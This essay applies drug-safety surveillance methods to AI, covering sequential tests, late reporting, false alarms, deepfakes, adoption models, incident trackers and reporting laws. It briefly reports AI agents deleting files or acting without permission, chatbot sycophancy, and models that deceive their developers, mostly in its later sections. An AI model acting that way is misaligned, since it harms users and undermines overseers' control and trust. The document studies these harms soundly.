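A regulator that looks at the data every month will find harm sooner than one that waits five years, but it will also have more chances to mistake chance for harm. If a harmless drug has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 12 independent tests, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Monthly checks of accumulating data reuse the earlier data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

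Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each check. One method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), compares how well two explanations fit the data: that the product has no effect, and that it raises the risk by the amount observed. For a simple count of cases, the score is

score = c × log(c/μ) − (c − μ),

where c is the number of cases so far, μ is the number expected if the product is harmless, and log is the natural logarithm. If c is no higher than μ, the score is zero. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, analysts calculate the threshold before monitoring begins, from the number of checks they plan, the amount of data they expect and the overall risk of a false alarm they will accept.

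Suppose a regulator expects 10 cases by now and investigates once the score reaches 3.5 (an invented threshold). With 16 cases the score is 1.5, which would be significant in a single test at the 5 per cent level but is below the regulator's threshold. With 20 cases the score is 3.9, and the regulator investigates. Because it checks often, the regulator therefore needs four more cases to start an investigation than it would with a single test.

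*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tried this method on old records from nine American health plans. The method detected four of five known drug harms, 13 to 39 months after monitoring started. It gave no signal for two controls, each pairing a drug with an illness thought to be unrelated to it. This is encouraging, but two controls are too few to show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

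Analysts can also use alpha spending, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm unevenly between checks. Allowing more of that risk in early checks makes it easier to catch a large harm quickly. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* warns that these methods usually assume that past data will not change. Late reports break this assumption, as would repeated changes to the software a company uses to detect distress in conversations.

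None of this corrects for background trends. When researchers used old data to test a system that monitors American vaccines weekly, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had led them to expect the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had been changing strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. This trend made the newer vaccine look worse than it was.

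A favourable trend can also hide real damage, as rising house prices hid bad loans. If young people's mental health were improving for other reasons, a chatbot that harmed some of them could spread while the overall figures got better. Comparing users with similar non-users over the same months largely removes the effect of such trends, as does an A/B test when a company introduces a new model.

### When delay makes harm look worse

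People sometimes report harm only after it has been in the news, which can make a falling risk look like a rising one. VigiBase contains 2,422 reports of heart attacks among people taking Vioxx. About 93 per cent of those heart attacks happened before Merck withdrew the drug, but doctors and patients reported them afterwards. Reports surged in 2006 and again in 2008, when hardly anybody could still have been taking Vioxx. Patadia and colleagues attribute the increase to publicity, and suggest that lawsuits may also have encouraged people to report old cases.

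Reports of harm from chatbots will probably follow a similar pattern after prominent lawsuits. Analysts should therefore sort them by the date the harm happened, though the most recent months will look safer than they were until the late reports arrive.

Early estimates of harm also tend to be too high. In the placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx, the rate of deaths and cardiovascular events was 118 per cent higher on the drug than on placebo by December 2000, but only 35 per cent higher by June 2001 and 43 per cent higher by September 2004. The estimate from the European records was 4.5 times the risk of a heart attack in 2000 and later settled at about twice the risk. When data are scarce, an estimate usually has to be large to stand out from chance, so the first estimates to attract attention often overstate the harm, even when the product is in fact harmful.

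Some early harm also fades. Pupils may do worse in the first term with a new tool and catch up once their teachers learn to use it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a smaller effect of robots on employment when they extended their data to 2014. In these cases the visible-share formula would give too high a forecast, because it assumes that later users are harmed as often as the first ones. Multiplying today's known cases by eight gives a reasonable forecast only if the product, its users and their ways of coping stay the same.

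### Which methods could work for AI?

Some of these methods need nothing more than public figures, while others need records that no single organisation has.

| Method | Data needed | Who could use it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible share | Number of users at different dates | Anyone, roughly |
| Rule of three | Number of people followed, and for how long | Anyone who runs a trial |
| Following each year's new users | Start dates and later outcomes | Developers, for what happens inside the product |
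| Repeated checks with a corrected threshold | A regular count and an expected count | Developers and statistical agencies |
| Cumulative meta-analysis | Several trials that measure the same outcome | Education researchers, and others as trials accumulate |
| Comparing people with their own past | Dates of use and dates of illness | Almost nobody |

Mental health data lack a link between chatbot use and illness. The European databases could be used to detect the danger of Vioxx because they recorded both prescriptions and heart attacks. Hospital records show when someone was admitted with psychosis, but they mention chatbots only if the patient brought them up. The chatbot's developer knows when the person used it and which model answered, but not that the person went to hospital. Bengio and colleagues note that even for well-documented misuse, such as AI-generated scams and fake intimate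 images, there is limited systematic data on how common and severe the harm is.

Researchers could link medical records to chatbot use for a panel of volunteers who agreed to share their records and basic data about their use. The developer would need to supply only dates, hours of use and model versions, so nobody would have to read the conversations. The researchers could then compare each person's chatbot use in the weeks before a crisis with their use months earlier. This design suits a sudden illness better than a slow one such as growing dependence. Researchers would also have to check whether early symptoms had led to the heavy use. Drug researchers face the same problem when a doctor prescribes a painkiller for the first signs of an undiagnosed disease. Patadia and colleagues used a statistical check to screen out such cases.

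Measuring harm to skills and jobs depends much less on developers, because researchers can measure skills with tests taken without AI and track jobs through tax records. But somebody would have to start recording who used AI, and how much, before anyone knew whether it did harm.

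## False alarms and who acts on a warning

Better records of who uses AI would help researchers detect more harms, but would also lead to more false alarms. These can waste money, delay something useful and make people less willing to believe the next warning.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose researchers suspect a technology of 100 different harms, of which 10 are real. Their test detects 80 per cent of the real harms, so it raises 8 correct alarms and misses 2 harms. It also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 90 suspicions, which adds 18 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

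8/(8 + 18) = 31 per cent,

even though the test gives the right answer for 80 of the 100 suspicions. Most of the alarms are false because mistaken suspicions outnumber real harms by nine to one. If half the suspicions had been correct, 80 per cent of the alarms would have been true.

A stricter test might catch only half of the real harms but wrongly flag only 5 per cent of the rest. It would raise 5 true alarms and on average 4.5 false ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be true. But it would miss 5 real harms instead of 2.

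Which test is better depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Responding to all 26 alarms from the first test would prevent 8 harms. This is worthwhile if preventing one harm is worth more than 26/8 = 3.25 times the burden of one response. A reminder to take a break from a chatbot would easily meet this condition, but withdrawing a product that a billion people use might not.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

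Critics of early regulation often argue that it mostly protects people from imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The table shows how many cases in their full list received each verdict.

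| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that regulators ignored.

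The review is much better evidence about the critics' lists than about how often warnings are false. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by people looking for overreactions. They had a reason to pick the most convincing examples, so it is striking that so few proved to be false alarms. But they also picked famous controversies, and would probably have missed a false alarm that led to a minor rule and was then forgotten. To estimate how often warnings are false, researchers would need a sample drawn from all warnings.

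The result also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Among the 32 cases with a clear verdict of real or false, 4 were false, or 12.5 per cent. If all 32 unsettled risks turned out not to exist, and regulators had acted on each of them, the false share would be 36 of 64, or 56 per cent. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the analysis classified some highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he said it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

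The definition also leaves out false alarms that did damage without any regulation. Many British parents refused the MMR vaccine for their children after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, even though no health agency stopped giving it. Large studies found no link.

The swine flu case shows how a false alarm can harm people directly. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at an American army base, and one died. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The expected epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December because of reports that some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The syndrome affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer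 than one in a million other people.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials thought distributing it would then take too long, with the response time exceeding the lead time. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew, and they may be right. But the government could also have spent money on faster distribution, which would have made it safer to wait.

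### Did deepfakes swing elections?

Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of these forecasts, cites one warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a survey in which 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan checked the forecasts against a database of AI use in elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many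 misleading items made without AI as with it.

The database probably missed many cases, and a count of fakes doesn't measure how many people saw them or changed their vote as a result. *Don't Panic Yet* helps to fill that gap by describing an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. A convincing fake might work differently from an ordinary advert, but it also has to compete with everything else voters see and already believe.

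Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that there is too little data to declare that AI had no effect in 2024. That is a fair warning against the strongest sceptical claims, but the forecast was that deepfakes would have a large effect, and nobody has found one. As with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, whether the alarm was false depends on exactly what people predicted. Politicians and their supporters did use deepfakes, as predicted, but the prediction that the fakes would decide national elections was probably a false alarm.

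Governments acted on the warning. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the US communications regulator banned AI-generated voices in such calls within days, and that sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. If these measures deterred people from making deepfakes, they may be part of the reason the warning looks false. The R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* says most of the state laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect. A federal court struck down California's attempt to ban deceptive election deepfakes because it violated freedom of speech.

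Campaigns also used deepfakes in the run-up to the US midterms of November 2026. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) had described the previous year's deepfakes as the "tip of the iceberg". The Express Tribune reports that a Republican candidate's campaign in Georgia made a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. When that report appeared in March, the Republican committee for Senate races had used deepfakes, but the Democrats' national campaign committees had not. The video shows that a campaign was willing to fabricate an opponent's words, but not that doing so changed any votes.

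EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election* reports that the governing party relied heavily on AI-generated content without success. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that deepfakes can win a national election. But many things decide an election, and a national result would not reveal whether an advert had moved a few thousand votes in one close race.

The alarm may have drawn attention away from other problems, such as sexual deepfakes, which no US federal law covered until 2025. Chatbots also give voters wrong information without anyone intending it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that chatbots often answer election questions incorrectly, and that users are not clearly told this.

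### Slower adoption or faster learning?

Waiting for certainty before using a technology could mean giving up large benefits if many warnings are false, but using it straight away could be worse if some harms are impossible to undo. Economists have tried to work out when each risk is greater.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving new one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt it only when

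extra output this year > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a danger would reveal itself, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the total future loss from being stuck. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should adopt the technology. In their example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 5 per cent, so after 20 years without a disaster μ would be about 8 per cent.

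They also assume in this example that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and rapid growth makes a short delay less costly by comparison. Firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage.

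The key assumption is that society learns about the danger over time, no matter how few sectors use the technology. This is plausible for a danger that testers can find in a laboratory, but much less so for an effect on hiring or on how children learn. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people about the risks, but leave this for later research. The case for delay disappears if every sector can switch back (η = 0). And if the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

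Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods. In an example with invented numbers, using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per year, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage of 4 per year. The expected result of the first year is

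1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2.

Without any learning, it would be better not to start. But suppose a year of use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can then stop. In the second year there is a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 30 per cent chance of stopping and gaining nothing, which is worth 0.7. Subtracting the first year's expected loss of 0.2 leaves 0.5, so it is worth accepting that loss in order to learn.

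If nobody can stop, the expected result for the second year is also −0.2, and full use is a mistake. The table gives Gans's conclusions about how the chance to learn changes early adoption. An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm even without learning more.

| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, while mild pessimists should start on a small scale |
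| As time passes | No change | Optimists should slow down, while pessimists should not change their plans |

Gans's argument for speed therefore fails when adoption is irreversible, the case that most worries Acemoglu and Lensman. It also fails when harm appears too late, because his model assumes that early use can reveal the harm before people make their next decision. If a harm takes three years to appear and the decision comes after one, rapid adoption exposes more people without revealing the harm in time.

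Society can also learn from use when only some people use the technology. A well-designed comparison needs only a limited number of people, although Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to adoption. For signs of psychosis among chatbot users, two groups of about 148,000 could be enough. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. This is close to what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely while the most dangerous ones wait. For slow harms, the two sides disagree less about policy than their models suggest, provided somebody measures the results of the early use.

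### What people are watching now

The best-known trackers are incident databases. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses AI to find cases in international news and lists more than 17,000, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit cases and has more than 1,600 reports. Both are useful for sudden events with an identifiable victim, such as a fraud or a car crash. They would miss most slow harms, because individual cases, such as a graduate not getting an interview, don't make the news.

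Rowe and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, tested whether public posts could give an earlier signal. They used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 that seemed to describe harm or distress from AI. The model then sorted these posts into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones.

Posts from people grieving for an AI companion surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired that model permanently. Both surges were visible in the data within days. Complaints about AI agents that deleted files or took other actions without permission rose steeply in early 2026. Other trends were slower. For example, the share of posts about exaggerated claims for AI rose steadily, and many of those posts came from people whose managers had pushed AI on them at work.

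The search produced many false alarms. When the researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had selected, about 15 were not about AI harm, which suggests that roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts were false alarms. They estimated that the model caught 97 per cent of relevant posts, but they used a sample in which half the posts were ones the model had selected, while rejected posts were far more common in the full collection. The check found about one relevant post among 50 rejected ones. If the same were true of all the rejected posts, some 5 million, the model would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught nearer 80 per cent. One post is too few for a reliable estimate, but 97 per cent is probably too high.

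Public posts can reveal a slow harm if the people affected notice it and blame AI. A doctor who hasn't noticed their attention slipping would not post about it. More than 70 per cent of the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues studied described harm to the person posting, and concerns such as the concentration of power were too rare to form a category. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues describe their method as a way to find problems that need closer study, and they have not yet tested whether users' worries predict later harm.

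Companies' own reports draw on much better data. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis and Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations could both become warnings of slow harm if the companies repeated them regularly with the same method. But a company's chat logs don't show what happens to people who never use its product, and each company decides for itself what to publish.

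The law now requires some reporting. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems such as recruitment software | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Postponed in practice, mostly until December 2027 |
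| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Applies since January 2026 |

The EU defines a serious incident fairly broadly, as one that leads even indirectly to a death, serious harm to somebody's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, among other harms. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could qualify, but somebody first has to connect the death with the chatbot. If depression rose slightly among millions of users, there would be no single incident to report. The postponed rules for high-risk systems would help more with slow harms, because they also require providers to collect data on how a system performs throughout its life.

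SB 53 covers much less. Its critical safety incidents are mainly catastrophes, deaths or injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled models, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If AI cost a million young people $2,000 each over five years, the loss would total $2 billion, but no company would have to report it.

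### Deciding in advance

To know when to act on a measurement, people need to know what level should cause concern. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures that computer scientists had proposed for checking whether AI systems meet ethical principles, and many came with no guidance on that level. Most examined the model or its output. Only a quarter examined how people interact with the system, where dependence or a loss of skill would appear.

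A useful threshold specifies the measure, the level, the action that follows and the person who must take it. For example, before releasing a new model, a company could commit to restoring the old one if signs of psychosis became a third more common among users of the new model than among users kept on the old one. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy in April 2025.

One measure can have two thresholds. In the example of 100 suspected harms, the looser threshold could trigger a closer investigation, which is cheap, and the stricter one could trigger a withdrawal. Investigators would then look into 26 of the suspected harms, and the company would withdraw the product in only about 9 or 10 cases.

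If crossing a threshold has consequences, people have a reason to keep the measurement below it. A company could narrow its definition of distress, or train a model to steer users away from the phrases its software detects. An outside auditor could make this harder by applying an unchanged method to a random sample of conversations, but the auditor would then have access to very private messages.

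Independent access would also make it harder for a company to keep unwelcome findings to itself, as Meta did with some of its research on teenagers. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The risk to privacy may be greater with chatbots, because people tell them things they would never post. One Reddit user in the study by Rowe and colleagues had used a chatbot as a therapist and later deleted the account, but was still "terrified" that the police would see the conversations or that they would leak. If people expect researchers to read their messages, some may stop asking for help. It is safer for researchers to send their analysis to the company and receive only totals, though they must then trust that the company has run it on complete data.

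Staggered release produces evidence about causation while most people are still waiting for the update. Its main drawback is delay. If an update prevents suicides, keeping it from half the users for a year could lead to more deaths. A permanent holdout group can be much smaller. With 1.2 billion users, a group of 148,000 would be about one person in 8,000. But a group that size is enough only for harms that appear quickly among users themselves. To study a harm that takes three years to appear, the company would have to keep the group on an old model that long, and many of them would probably switch to a competitor's chatbot.

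Withholding AI from individual users also reveals little about harm to other people. If AI leads firms to hire fewer graduates, graduates who don't use it lose opportunities too. Researchers would need to compare whole firms, schools or towns, as Braghieri and colleagues did when they compared colleges that had Facebook with colleges still waiting for it. An AI developer could not respond to such a finding alone, because it does not decide whom other firms hire. A government could agree beforehand to subsidise traineeships if the hiring gap passed a certain level. If that turned out to be a false alarm, the government would have paid to train some people who would have found jobs anyway.
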